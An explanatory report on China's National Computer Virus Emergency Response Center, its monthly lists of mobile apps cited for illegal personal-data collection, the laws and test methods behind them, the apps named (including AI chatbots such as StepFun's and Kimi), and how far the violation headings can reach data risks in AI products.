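# China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and its lists of apps that illegally collect personal data

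## The Center, the laws it applies and the history of its lists

On 24 November 2026, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) named 86 mobile apps that had illegally collected or used personal data in its tests, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家计算机病毒应急处理中心检测发现86款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). The list groups the apps by type of violation and gives the store or platform each app came from and, usually, the version CVERC tested.

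In the autumn of 2026 CVERC published such a list about once a month. Most entries are everyday services. The November list, which the regional news site 内蒙古新闻网 reprinted in *赶紧卸载！正在违规收集个人信息！* (2026), includes the ride-hailing app Grab, the Chinese edition of the language app Duolingo and the credit card app of the Postal Savings Bank of China. Many others are mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. An app can appear under more than one violation, as Grab does, so the counts for each violation overlap.

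### What CVERC is and whom it answers to

CVERC began by fighting computer viruses and is based in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing. Its founding year is uncertain, but it was operating by spring 2001. CERNET's *Viruses the Subject of New Survey* (2001), a news item from China's education and research network, describes the centre carrying out the country's first nationwide survey of computer viruses. Users scanned their files with anti-virus software, then submitted reports and a questionnaire through a website. CVERC also investigates cyberattacks. In September 2022 it accused the US National Security Agency of "tens of thousands of malicious attacks" on Chinese targets, including a university in Xi'an, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022).

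English-language sources disagree about who oversees CVERC. The regulatory news service MLex, in *China flags 68 apps for data violations* (2025), calls it a technical unit under the country's internet regulator. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth calls it "non-governmental" in a National Law Review article, *China NGO Identifies 70 Apps in Violation of National Privacy Law* (2025). Research Professional News, in *Report alleges US National Security Agency infiltrated Northwestern Polytechnical University networks*, describes it as a research institute affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry.

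The Chinese evidence favours the police ministry. A bureau of the MPS sponsored the 2001 survey. Under the rules of that period, the ministry's network security department supervised all virus control, and only institutions it had approved could officially determine that a piece of code was a virus. The Beijing municipal government's list of software testing bodies (*软件检测机构名单*) gives a supervising department for each entry, and appears to group a Tianjin test centre for anti-virus products under the MPS. That centre is in the same city as CVERC and works in CVERC's original field, but the list does not show whether the two are one organisation.

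Part of the confusion may come from the similar name of the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team (CNCERT), which describes itself as non-governmental and has answered to the internet regulator since a government reorganisation in 2018. Both the MLex description and the law firm's fit CNCERT better than they fit CVERC. Still, the sponsored survey and the neighbouring test centre do not establish CVERC's formal status, which remains unsettled. It is safest to say only that CVERC has long-standing ties to the MPS.

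### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

The MPS also has a testing body that clearly belongs to it, since the ministry's name is part of the body's title. This is the Computer Information System Security Product Quality Supervision and Testing Center (the MPS testing centre). Its lists are shorter than CVERC's but otherwise look almost the same. It named 35 apps on 30 October 2026, in a notice carried by 扬子晚报, *公安部计算机信息系统安全产品质量监督检验中心检测发现35款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). It named 40 more on 3 December, according to 法治网's *违法违规收集使用个人信息 40款移动应用被点名* (2026). Each body retests the apps from its own previous list, so there are two separate series.

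News coverage makes the two bodies' lists hard to tell apart. On 3 December, the day the MPS testing centre's list of 40 apps came out, 内蒙古新闻网 ran CVERC's nine-day-old list of 86 under a headline urging readers to uninstall the apps at once. A few apps are on both lists. Both bodies took version 6.8 of the app 魔方星球 from the same store and failed it. Both also named 国铁吉讯, a service for rail passengers, but CVERC had tested the WeChat mini-program and the MPS testing centre the phone app. Readers can tell whose list it is from the opening sentence of the notice, which gives the testing body's name just before the number of apps.

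Both series reach the public through the National Cybersecurity Notification Center. Newspapers and websites copy the lists from there, in some cases from its WeChat account. The notices do not identify it as a tester or name its parent body. If a headline attributes a list to the Notification Center, readers therefore cannot tell from the headline who tested the apps.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes its own lists, which are separate from the other two series, although the CAC acts under the same yearly campaign. It named 33 apps on 27 April 2026, according to the compliance vendor Captain Compliance's *CAC Issues Public Notice on Personal Information Collection Violations in 33 Apps*, and 30 on 11 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration identified 30 mobile applications in violation of personal information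 protection*.

Several agencies do similar work, and this overlap has a history. According to the commentary in Stanford University's DigiChina *Translation* of a Chinese document on cybersecurity authorities, the government created the CAC in 2014 to coordinate the agencies working on cyber policy. But the MPS never fully handed over its cybersecurity functions or settled into a subordinate role, and long bureaucratic disputes followed. The dispute DigiChina describes concerned critical infrastructure and network reviews, but the same two agencies also work on app privacy, and each has its own way of naming offenders.

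### The four legal texts

Each CVERC notice from the second half of 2026 opens by citing the same sources in the same order: the campaign announcement for the year, the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the Network Data Security Management Regulations and a set of official rules from 2019 for identifying illegal data collection by apps. These texts overlap a good deal. Roughly, the two laws set out the duties, the regulations add detail, and the 2019 rules turn the duties into things a tester can check on a phone.

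The **Cybersecurity Law**, in force since June 2017, is the oldest of them. A company that runs a network service must publish its rules for collecting data, state the purpose, method and scope, and obtain the user's consent. It may not collect personal information unrelated to its service. It must keep the data secure, and users can demand that it correct errors or delete data it has collected unlawfully. Older commentary cites these duties as Articles 41 to 43, but an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 changed the numbering by inserting new articles earlier in the law.

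The **PIPL** has applied since 1 November 2021 and is the most detailed on almost every point. It places its duties on the "personal information handler", meaning the organisation or person that decides why and how to process the data. For an app that is normally the operator. The main duties are these:

- *Notice* (Article 17). Before processing any data, the operator must tell people who it is, how to contact it, what it will process and why, and how long it will keep the data. It must do so conspicuously and in clear language.
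- *Consent* (Articles 13 to 15). Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and it must be easy to withdraw. The law also recognises other grounds for processing, such as data that a contract with the user makes necessary.
- *Necessity* (Article 6). The operator may collect only the minimum that its stated purpose requires.
- *Separate consent* (Articles 23, 29 and 39). Some acts need a consent of their own, which the operator cannot fold into a general agreement. They include passing data to another handler, processing sensitive data such as health records or fingerprints, and sending data abroad.
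- *Deletion* (Article 47). The operator must delete data once it has achieved the purpose or the user has withdrawn consent.
- *Security* (Article 51). Suitable measures include encryption and de-identification, which means processing data so that it no longer points to a particular person without additional information.

For children under 14 the operator also needs a parent's or guardian's consent and a dedicated set of processing rules (Article 31).

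CVERC takes some of its headings almost word for word from this law. In its notice of 14 August 2026, the heading on transfers abroad keeps the law's phrase "rights under this Law", although the notice is not itself a law. The Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 printed the notice in *国家计算机病毒应急处理中心检测发现75款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026).

The **Network Data Security Management Regulations**, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 1 January 2025 and add detail to the PIPL's general duties. Operators must tell users the purpose, method and types of data, in a list or similar form, both for what they collect and for what they pass to others. This matters for apps with built-in software development kits (SDKs), third-party code that may collect data independently. Operators may not obtain consent by misleading or pressuring people, or keep asking after someone has refused. They must also delete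 or anonymise data that an app collects automatically but does not need.

The last text is the **2019 identification method**, which four agencies issued jointly: the CAC, the MPS, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the State Administration for Market Regulation. It sorts illegal behaviour into six groups:

1. publishing no rules on data collection;
2. failing to state the purpose, method and scope;
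3. collecting data without consent;
4. collecting data unrelated to the service;
5. passing data to others without consent;
6. offering no working way to delete or correct data, or to complain.

It lists signs to look for under each group. For example, a privacy policy counts as hard to reach if it takes more than four taps from the app's main screen. An operator that handles deletion requests by hand must promise to finish within 15 working days. The method is older than the PIPL and does not cover separate consent, which is one reason CVERC needs both documents.

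CVERC also applies rules beyond the four texts, using the words "and other laws and regulations" at the end of its formula. In August 2026, for example, it cited one app for offering face recognition as the only way to verify identity. The CAC and the MPS prohibited this in separate rules on facial recognition issued in 2025.

### From the 2019 crackdown to monthly lists

The public naming of apps goes back to a campaign that the same four agencies announced in January 2019. They set up a working group on apps, which had received 5,500 reports of illegal data collection by mid-June, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interagency Group Calls Out Apps for Illegally Collecting User Data* (2019). The largest share, 31.2%, was about apps that collected data they did not need. Other reports were about apps with no public privacy policy (19%), accounts or data that users could not delete (16.3%),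 apps that forced users to accept all data collection as a bundle (9.6%), and apps that collected data before or without consent (8.1%). The identification method, which followed at the end of that year, covers all of these complaints.

At first the working group dealt with offenders directly. In April 2019 it reprimanded the operators of 30 apps for serious violations, and all of them fixed the problems within a month or after a reminder. On 11 July it published a list of 30 other apps and gave their operators 30 days. Ten of those apps, including the Bank of China's, had no privacy policy. The other 20, including the dating app Tantan, required users to grant excessive access to data. DigiChina read the change as a possible move from private reprimands to public naming, but noted that the group might still have been deciding which was more effective. Lists have continued to appear in the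 seven years since, which suggests that public naming became the preferred method.

CVERC's own early lists were short, with 18 apps in July 2021 and 14 in August. The PIPL did not take effect until that November, so the main statute behind those lists was the Cybersecurity Law.

CVERC's long lists are part of the yearly campaigns. In March 2025 the four agencies announced a series of special actions on personal information for that year. CVERC's April list still had only 13 apps, but its July list had 68, and MLex described the tests behind the July list as part of a broader campaign by the central authorities. Digital Policy Alert dates the 2026 campaign to 2 April. The notices list the CAC, MIIT and the MPS as the agencies behind that campaign, and no longer include the market regulator.

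The table gives the size of CVERC's lists since April 2025. It leaves out the lists of the MPS testing centre and the CAC, and it is incomplete, particularly for the months between August 2025 and July 2026.

| CVERC list | Apps named |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 13 |
| July 2025 | 68 |
| 13 August 2025 | 70 |
| January 2026 | 71 |
| July 2026 | 72 |
| 14 August 2026 | 75 |
| September 2026 | 82 |
| 26 October 2026 | 84 |
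| 24 November 2026 | 86 |

The July 2026 figure comes from 内蒙古新闻网's *72款移动应用违规收集个人信息被通报* (2026), and the October figure comes from 凤凰网's *违法违规收集使用个人信息，“东方甄选”等84款移动应用被通报* (2026). The retest note in the August notice also gives 72 as the number of apps on the previous list, so no CVERC list is missing between the July and August lists.

Most of the growth came in one step, between April and July 2025, when the lists became five times as long. They hardly grew from then until July 2026. In the second half of 2026 they grew steadily but modestly, by 14 apps in about four and a half months. CVERC publishes how many apps failed but not how many it tested, so this rise does not show that Chinese apps were getting worse. Testing more apps would also make the lists longer.

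## How apps are tested and what they are cited for

CVERC based its list of 24 November 2026 on tests that ran from 16 October to 9 November. The notice, which 内蒙古新闻网 reprinted in full, groups the 86 apps under 13 headings. Entries for ordinary apps give the source and version number, while those for mini-programs give only the platform.

### From test to publication

CVERC appears to test apps almost continuously. It tested apps for the August list from 23 June to 28 July, according to the copy in 扬子晚报, and started on the September list the next day. That round ended on 4 September, according to 凤凰网's *快卸载！可能正在泄露你的个人信息* (2026). The October list probably covers the period between 5 September and 15 October, although the copy on 凤凰网 leaves out the test dates.

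CVERC publishes its lists about two weeks after the last test. The delay was 17 days in August 2026 and 15 days in November. In July 2025 it was 10 days, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Virus Emergency Response Centre issued ruling*. CVERC does not explain what it does in that time. An operator may well have released a new version of its app before the list comes out.

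CVERC also does not disclose how it chooses apps or how many pass. The industry ministry, MIIT, discloses slightly more about its own lists. When it named 17 apps and SDKs in October 2026, it said outside testing bodies had found them in spot checks, according to 央视新闻's *速自查 这17款App及SDK存在侵害用户权益行为* (2026).

Similar services tend to appear together on CVERC's lists, which hints at how it selects apps. The July 2026 list has at least five laundry services, the September list about a dozen apps for stock market investors, and the October list seven apps for city metros. CVERC may be working through one type of service at a time. These types of service may also comply unusually badly, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without the names of the apps that passed.

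The largest gap in what CVERC publishes is the technical evidence. The phone maker vivo tests apps for its developers partly against the same 2019 identification method. One of its reports, *隐私与合规检测报告* (2024), identifies the tested file by its package name and its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the result of each check, warns that some results may be wrong, and recommends manual verification where necessary. CVERC publishes none of this, so readers learn which heading an app failed under, but not which data it took, where the data went or how the tester knew.

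CVERC does not appear to have published its test procedure either. China has a national specification for testing how apps handle personal information, *GB/T 42582-2023* (2023), but CVERC's notices do not cite it. The best public guide to what its testers look for is therefore the 2019 method, which describes 31 kinds of behaviour in six groups.

### The violation headings

The table compares the last four lists. It groups headings on the same subject because their wording varies slightly from month to month.

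| Violation | August (75 apps) | September (82) | October (84) | November (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection not itemised, including by third-party code | 39 | 49 | 45 | 55 |
| Weak security | 22 | 13 | 12 | 29 |
| Poor notice at first launch | 26 | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| Data shared without separate consent | 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| No privacy policy | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| No working correction, deletion or account closure | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
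| No easy way to withdraw consent | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Children's data | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Collection before consent | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Other headings | 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| **All citations** | **125** | **118** | **103** | **127** |

The November headings add up to 127 citations for 86 apps because 29 of the apps appear more than once. The other 57 have one citation each. The online classroom app 文旌课堂 has the most, with five.

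#### Collection that the privacy policy does not itemise

This is the largest group in all four lists, at 52% to 64% of the apps. The heading covers data that the app collects and data that third parties collect through SDKs, such as those for advertising or maps. A tester would identify the SDKs in the app, observe what data each one reads, and check whether the privacy policy states the purpose, method and scope. If any of these is missing, the operator has breached its duty to inform users.

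CVERC cited 33 of the 55 apps on its November list, including Duolingo and the Postal Savings Bank of China's credit card app, only for incomplete privacy policies. It did not report that these apps had leaked data or collected more than they needed.

None of the four lists has a heading for collecting more than necessary, although this is one of the six groups in the 2019 method. A newspaper article about the September list, 科技日报's *热点回应丨信息保护靠规范约束，更要靠技术与监管追责* (2026), nonetheless describes the problem as "excessive collection". CVERC did cite apps for collecting more than necessary in August 2025, according to the law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

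Yan Huaizhi, who heads a network security institute at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told 科技日报 that the main problem was operators failing to explain their data collection clearly. But Yan also thinks that violations are usually deliberate, since user profiles are worth money and nobody along the chain of suppliers checks what SDKs collect. This is thin evidence of intent, because a lack of checks could equally result from carelessness. As an example of a developer evading detection, Yan cited a Windows video player with a hidden backdoor. CNCERT had investigated the player, but it was not on CVERC's list.

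CVERC sometimes tests SDKs separately from apps. It named an advertising SDK in September and a mobile game SDK in October. This could be efficient, because a fault in one SDK can affect every app that contains it.

#### Missing or hidden privacy policies

A missing privacy policy is the easiest violation to spot. Of the 24 entries under this heading in the four lists, 15 are mini-programs on Baidu, including those of a cancer hospital in Fujian and a children's hospital in Jiangxi.

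The heading on poor notice combines several faults. The app may not prompt users to read the policy when they first open the app, or the policy may be hard to find. It may also omit the operator's name, its contact details or how long it keeps the data. When the 2019 method came out, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2020) explained that the recommended prompt was a pop-up with a summary and a link to the full text. CVERC does not specify which fault it found in each app.

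Mini-programs and service accounts (official accounts that organisations run inside WeChat) make up 63 of the 71 entries for poor notice. They reach users without passing through an ordinary app store, which Yan argues makes review standards harder to enforce. The rules still apply to them. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 胡 point out in *《信息安全技术 移动互联网应用程序（App）收集个人信息基本要求》要点解析* that the national standard on data collection by apps expressly covers mini-programs.

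#### Consent

In November, CVERC cited eight apps for passing personal data to another company without naming the recipient, explaining the purpose and obtaining separate consent. To check for this, a tester would record where the app sends data, then look for a specific request for the user's consent. One of the eight was the app of the online bank 中信百信银行. CVERC had cited HSBC's Chinese app under a similar heading in July, according to the list in 内蒙古新闻网.

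Fewer apps are cited for collecting data before consent. To check for this, the tester opens the app and, without touching anything, sees whether it already reads data or activates permissions. In September CVERC extended this category to apps that continue after the user taps "refuse" or that keep asking.

CVERC also cited two mini-programs in November for processing sensitive data without separate consent.

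#### Deletion, withdrawal and personalised marketing

To find some faults, a tester would have to submit a request to correct or delete data or close the account, then wait to see whether the operator does so in time. Five apps failed this check in November. One of the five, 文旌课堂, also failed to handle complaints within the promised period, as did an app for investors, 天相股多多. The 2019 method allows up to 15 working days for each request or complaint, so these checks may account for part of the long test period.

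Two other apps offered no way to withdraw consent. Three sent users personalised content or marketing but offered neither a version that ignored their personal characteristics nor an easy way to refuse.

#### Children's data

In November, CVERC cited three apps, including an English reading aid and an app for checking bus times, for lacking the dedicated rules required for data about children under 14. In October, it cited East Buy (东方甄选), a shopping app, under a heading that also covers failure to get a guardian's consent.

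#### Weak security

The November heading refers to a lack of effective measures against unauthorised access, leaks, tampering and loss. A tester might find that an app sends data unencrypted or that its server shows one user's records to another. CVERC does not describe the flaws, which may protect users until the operator has fixed them, but readers cannot tell minor flaws from serious ones from the list.

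The number of citations rose from 12 in October to 29 in November, though the wording of the heading was identical. Apps may have become less secure, or CVERC may have chosen different apps or tested security more thoroughly. August's figure of 22 is harder to compare because the heading then mentioned only measures such as encryption and de-identification.

#### Face recognition

To check whether an app requires face recognition to verify identity, a tester would decline the face scan and look for another option. CVERC cited one app, the medical staff service 160医护, in November for offering no alternative.

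#### Counts from other testing bodies

The MPS testing centre classifies violations differently. 内蒙古新闻网's *国家网络与信息安全信息通报中心通报40款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026) reproduces the centre's June list of 40 apps, mostly study apps. The list puts 25 apps under collection or use without consent and only three under incomplete or inaccurate disclosure. CVERC's November list is almost the reverse, with two apps under collection before consent and 55 under undisclosed collection. The two bodies work from the same laws, so at least part of the difference probably comes from how they test and classify apps, and adding their counts together would be misleading.

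### Two apps with several citations

**Grab**, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing app, appears under three headings in November. CVERC tested version 5.432.200 from phone maker OPPO's app store. It found that the app gave users poor notice at first launch, did not itemise its data collection in the privacy policy, and started collecting data or activating permissions before users had agreed. CVERC does not disclose what data was involved. A ride-hailing app needs location data, for example, but must still ask users before collecting it.

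The **app store on the Zhuangyuanlang S10Pro** (状元郎博士 S10Pro) has seven citations in August, more than any other app in the four lists. The S10Pro appears to be a study device, since it has a built-in "learning platform". CVERC cited its app store for:

- poor notice at first launch;
- collection that the privacy policy did not itemise;
- passing data to others without proper consent;
- collecting data or activating permissions before consent;
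- failing to provide proper correction, deletion or account closure;
- mishandling children's data;
- sending data abroad without the required notice and separate consent.

It was the only app in that list cited for transfers abroad. CVERC also named the learning platform and the device itself, both for having no privacy policy. The entry for the device gives the online marketplace Pinduoduo as its source, so CVERC presumably bought one there. The lists therefore cover more than apps that people choose to download, since the owner of a device like this may never have chosen its software.

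The number of citations is a poor measure of harm, because one serious leak could hurt users more than four faults in a privacy policy. Yet ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms* (2026) places a car-sharing mini-program with four citations among September's "most severe offenders".

### The apps on the lists

Judging by their names, most apps on the November list are for education (about 25), health (18), transport (16) or finance (12). The education apps mainly teach languages or prepare people for exams. The health apps include those of large public hospitals and several for doctors and nurses. The transport apps include ride-hailing services, tools for lorry drivers and the Xiamen metro's mini-program, and the finance apps include those of several lenders and two insurers. AI products, such as StepFun's assistant, listed in August, are a small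 minority.

Many of the operators are well known:

- *August:* the store of the drone maker DJI, for undisclosed collection, weak security and no easy way to withdraw consent.
- *September:* the news service Sina Finance, for weak security, and the medical platform 丁香医生, for undisclosed collection.
- *October:* East Buy, for undisclosed collection as well as children's data, and Shanghai's Pudong airport, for poor notice and undisclosed collection.
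- *November:* Duolingo, for undisclosed collection, and the fast-food chain Dicos, for weak security.

Public bodies and large companies appear on the lists alongside small developers. CVERC may deliberately choose apps with many users or sensitive data, so this mix is not evidence that all types of operator are equally likely to fail.

### Versions and download sources

A citation applies to one copy of an app, from one source, at one time. Of the 86 entries in November, 42 were copies from the stores of phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi, nine were from Tencent's store, and 18 were from other app stores and general download sites. The remaining 17 were mini-programs or service accounts. In September, other app stores and general download sites supplied 24 of the 50 copies that were not mini-programs or service accounts.

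Some of these sources have little connection to the developer. CVERC took 丁香医生 from a software download site, 多多软件站, and a yoga app from 脚本之家, a website for programmers. Sites like these may keep old versions or host copies that the developer did not upload. DJI's store app and Duolingo came from third-party app stores, PP助手 and 360手机助手. CVERC does not report whether it compared any of these copies with the developer's own.

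However, third-party copies are not always out of date. CVERC tested version 6.104.5 of Duolingo, while the download site 3DM手游 was offering version 6.92.6 in mid-September. A car rental app on the September list, from PP助手, has a version number ending in 260820. If that means 20 August 2026, the copy was at most about two weeks old when CVERC tested it.

None of the copies in the four lists came from Apple's App Store, so the citations cover Android apps, mini-programs, service accounts, SDKs and one study device. An iPhone version of a named app may behave differently. Android users can compare their version number and download source with the entry. This comparison is impossible for mini-programs because CVERC gives no version, and the operator may have changed the program since the test.

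## AI chatbots and AI-assisted apps on the lists

AI products are rare on CVERC's lists. The four lists from August to November 2026 have 327 entries in total, and only one, the chatbot 阶跃AI from the Chinese startup StepFun, is clearly an AI assistant. The best-known AI case is a list from May 2025 that included the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, but that list almost certainly came from the MPS testing centre, not CVERC.

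### StepFun's assistant

CVERC named 阶跃AI on 14 August 2026, after testing version 5.9.7 from Huawei's app store. It cited the app only for lacking "encryption, de-identification and other" technical security measures, according to the notice in 扬子晚报. It cited twenty-one other apps for the same reason, including an online pharmacy and several ride-hailing services.

As with its other security citations, CVERC does not describe the flaw. It could be minor, such as sending the phone's model number unencrypted, or serious, such as sending conversations unencrypted. Anyone who intercepts unencrypted conversations can read what users typed, which may include medical questions or work documents.

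CVERC also cited 阶跃AI only for how StepFun protected personal data, not for collecting it without consent, sharing it or leaving it out of the privacy policy. That is narrower than what is suggested by headlines such as MLex's *DJI, StepFun apps among 75 flagged by China over personal-data violations* (2026), and by the notice itself, which introduces all 75 apps as having illegally collected or used personal data.

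StepFun does not appear to have replied publicly. Its app is not on the next three lists, but it could still have failed the retest, because CVERC reports how many apps fail without naming them.

### Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan

In May 2025, the National Cybersecurity Notification Center published a list of 35 apps that included the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan. They belong to Moonshot AI and Zhipu, respectively, two of China's better-known AI startups. The tests ran from 16 April to 15 May on copies from Tencent's app store, Yingyongbao (应用宝), according to *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

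Kimi collected personal information with no direct link to what the app does, while Zhipu Qingyan collected more than users had authorised, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025). A chatbot might break the rule against unnecessary collection by, for example, reading the names of the other apps on a phone, even if the user had agreed. Zhipu's violation was a lack of consent, so it could involve data that the app had a good reason to use. MLex's summary does not identify the data in either case or give version numbers.

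Indirect evidence strongly suggests that the MPS testing centre tested Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, so they should not count as CVERC cases. The summary describes the tester only as "a public security-affiliated center", which could also mean CVERC, given its long-standing ties to the police ministry. But MLex's reports on the July 2025 list and on StepFun link CVERC to the internet regulator instead. The MPS testing centre was also publishing lists under the same 2025 campaign, including a list of 54 apps covered in 环球网's *违法违规收集使用个人信息 54款移动应用被通报*.

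The OECD entry's title can also mislead. It refers to "35 AI Chat Apps", but the entry's text, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes 35 mobile apps that included chatbots. MLex mentions AI companion and video editing apps among the others. It reports that apps among the 35 failed to itemise their data collection, routinely collected more than they needed, or gave users no way to correct or add to their information, but it does not say which apps had which faults.

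Neither the MLex summary nor the OECD entry includes a reply from Zhipu or Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company strictly complies with the PIPL and other laws, but the policy dates from more than a year after the listing, and this general statement does not address the finding.

### Other products with AI in them

The October 2026 CVERC list includes 健康记录仪-AI心率检测, which has "AI" in its name but is a health recorder that advertises AI heart-rate measurement, not an assistant. CVERC cited it only because its privacy policy did not itemise the data it collected, a fault it shared with 44 other apps on the list. The main concern with such an app is that it handles sensitive health data, however it measures a pulse.

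An app can also rely on AI without advertising it. The same list includes a photo translator with "Deepl" in its name. Such apps normally need machine learning both to read the words in a photo and to translate them. The list does not show whether the app has any connection to DeepL, a German translation company.

The MPS testing centre's list of 3 December 2026, published in 法治网, adds a study app with AI in its name, 欧拉AI学. It also includes 安诊儿, which appears to be a digital health assistant, and a homework-answer app that may or may not use AI to generate its answers. The table gives details of these five products. None of their operators appears to have replied publicly.

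| Product | Testing body and date | Version and source | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 健康记录仪-AI心率检测 (heart rate) | CVERC, 26 October 2026 | 1.2.1, Yingyongbao | Policy did not itemise data collection |
| 中英互译Deepl拍照翻译 (photo translation) | CVERC, 26 October 2026 | 3.3.4, Huawei | Policy did not itemise data collection |
| 欧拉AI学 (study) | MPS testing centre, 3 December 2026 | 2.89.00, 360手机助手 | Collected or used data without consent |
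| 安诊儿 (health) | MPS testing centre, 3 December 2026 | 1.0.66, Apple | Collected or used data without consent |
| 万能搜题答题 (homework answers) | MPS testing centre, 3 December 2026 | 1.0.0, Xiaomi | Published no rules on data collection |

Other cases are harder to classify. CVERC's September list, as copied by 凤凰网, has three apps whose names include 智投, short for "intelligent investing", but none whose names include "AI". The term 智投 can mean automated investment advice or just be marketing. CVERC cited version 1.31.0 of one of the three, 五星智投, for collection that its policy did not itemise, and the MPS testing centre cited version 1.32.1 in October for collecting data without consent, according to 扬子晚报. Two essay apps, 伴学作文 (listed in September) and 满分100分作文 (listed in October), might write text for pupils or only store model essays.

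AI assistants made up about 1% of CVERC's August list and, judging by app names, none of the next three. October's share is about 2% if the heart-rate app and the translator are included, and September's is below 4% even if all three investment apps count as AI products. The November list, as reported by 内蒙古新闻网, has no app with "AI" in its name and no obvious chatbot, companion or image generator. These are minimum figures, because many language, medical and scanning apps may have AI features that are not evident from their names.

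The share of AI products varies more on the MPS testing centre's lists. Kimi, Zhipu Qingyan and at least one AI companion made up about 9% or more of the May 2025 list. On the December 2026 list, two or three of the 40 apps were AI products. The July 2026 list, published in 内蒙古新闻网, and the October list have no app with "AI" in the name. The July list mostly covers transport, so the centre's choice of which services to test probably explains much of the variation.

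Information about CVERC's 2025 lists is less complete. MLex's summary of the July list mentions an electric car app, a bubble tea brand and a travel company but no AI assistant, though a short summary could easily leave one out.

CVERC might well find faults in more AI apps if it tested more of them, so the low numbers are not evidence that AI companies handle data well. CVERC most often cites apps for incomplete privacy policies, and *我国生成式人工智能App隐私政策研究* (2025), a study of the policies of nine representative Chinese generative AI apps, found that weak compliance and low transparency were common. Some policies were also too long or badly organised.

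### What the headings can catch in an AI product

No heading in CVERC's four latest lists mentions training models on conversations, drawing inferences about users or revealing personal data in a model's answers. Many of the headings draw on the 2019 identification method, which is older than today's chatbots. Some general headings can still apply to these risks, but mostly to the parts that a tester can see on a phone.

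If a company trains its model on conversations and its privacy policy does not mention this, CVERC could cite the app for incomplete disclosure. A tester can read the policy to see whether it mentions training, but cannot confirm what it says by testing the app on a phone. The phone sends each message to the company's servers to get an answer, and this traffic looks the same whether the company then deletes the message or keeps it for training.

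Even if the policy discloses that conversations are used for training, the company may need the user's consent. CVERC can check whether the app lets users withdraw that consent, delete their chat history, and close their account. It cannot check from the phone whether a conversation has already influenced a trained model, and deleting the original text does not remove that influence.

Data sharing can also be hard to check, because many AI apps pass the user's text to another company's model instead of running their own. If the app contacts that company directly, a tester can see the connection and look for a request for separate consent, but if the text goes through the app operator's server first, the tester sees only the transfer to that server. The legal position also depends on the contract, because the PIPL treats a supplier that processes data solely on the operator's instructions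 differently from one that uses it for its own purposes.

CVERC's headings cover inferences only when a company uses them. A chatbot may work out from someone's questions that the person is pregnant, in debt or looking for a new job. The heading on personalised marketing would apply if the company used such an inference to choose advertisements and offered no easy way to refuse them. It would not apply if the company only stored the inference, or if the chatbot used it to shape its answers.

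**Chatbot answers that reveal personal data** could come under the security heading. In April 2026, Kimi reportedly gave a user someone else's résumé during a routine task, with that person's name, phone number and work history. OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) describes the data as verified and reports that legal action is under way. CVERC's current heading covers leaks, so it seems to fit such a case, while the narrower August heading, under which StepFun failed, would fit less well.

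Such a leak is harder to find than a missing privacy policy, which a tester can notice whenever they open the app. A chatbot may reveal another person's data only once in many thousands of conversations, so a tester would need to send it a large number of carefully chosen prompts. Nothing in CVERC's notices indicates that the center does this.

**Excessive collection**, the fault found in Kimi in 2025, has no separate heading in CVERC's four latest lists, although the MPS testing centre still uses one. It is harder to judge in a chatbot than in most apps, because a general assistant that can send messages, edit photos and plan trips has some reason to ask for almost any data. Rules from 2021 set out the data necessary for 39 common types of app, but AI chatbots are not one of those types.

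### The rules on generative AI and who checks them

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, address several of these gaps. A company that trains a model on personal information needs consent or another legal basis. It may not collect unnecessary personal information from users, or unlawfully keep or share inputs that identify them. It must also handle requests to see, correct or delete personal information, and its service may not infringe people's privacy. The Measures have no separate rule on inferences about adults, so these fall mainly under the PIPL. A national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI followed in 2025, as the law firm 植德律师事务所 noted in the June issue of its *人工智能月刊* (2025). An earlier version, from 2024, had a more specific provision on training, under which users should be able to turn off the use of their inputs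 within four taps of the main screen.

CVERC's notices do not name the Interim Measures among their legal sources, although the phrase "other laws and regulations" could include them. Other bodies, above all the CAC, carry out most AI-specific supervision. Companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists the company's filings. A filing confirms that a service has gone through this process, but users cannot learn from it what happens to a particular conversation.

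The CAC also acts against apps already on the market. In November 2025 it issued warnings, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. Those rules help people recognise AI-generated material but do not govern how a chatbot handles their data.

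Two other cases relate more directly to the data risks. The September 2025 issue of 植德律师事务所's newsletter reports that the police penalised an AI company for processing sensitive personal information without first assessing the impact on people's privacy. It also reports that the emergency response team CNCERT published typical security flaws that outside testers had found in AI models. This kind of crowd-testing is better suited than a standard app test to finding leaks in a model's answers, because many people can try different prompts. But neither the CAC nor any of the testing bodies appears to publish regular results for each product on whether AI companies train on users' conversations lawfully.

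## What happens to named apps and how the police are involved

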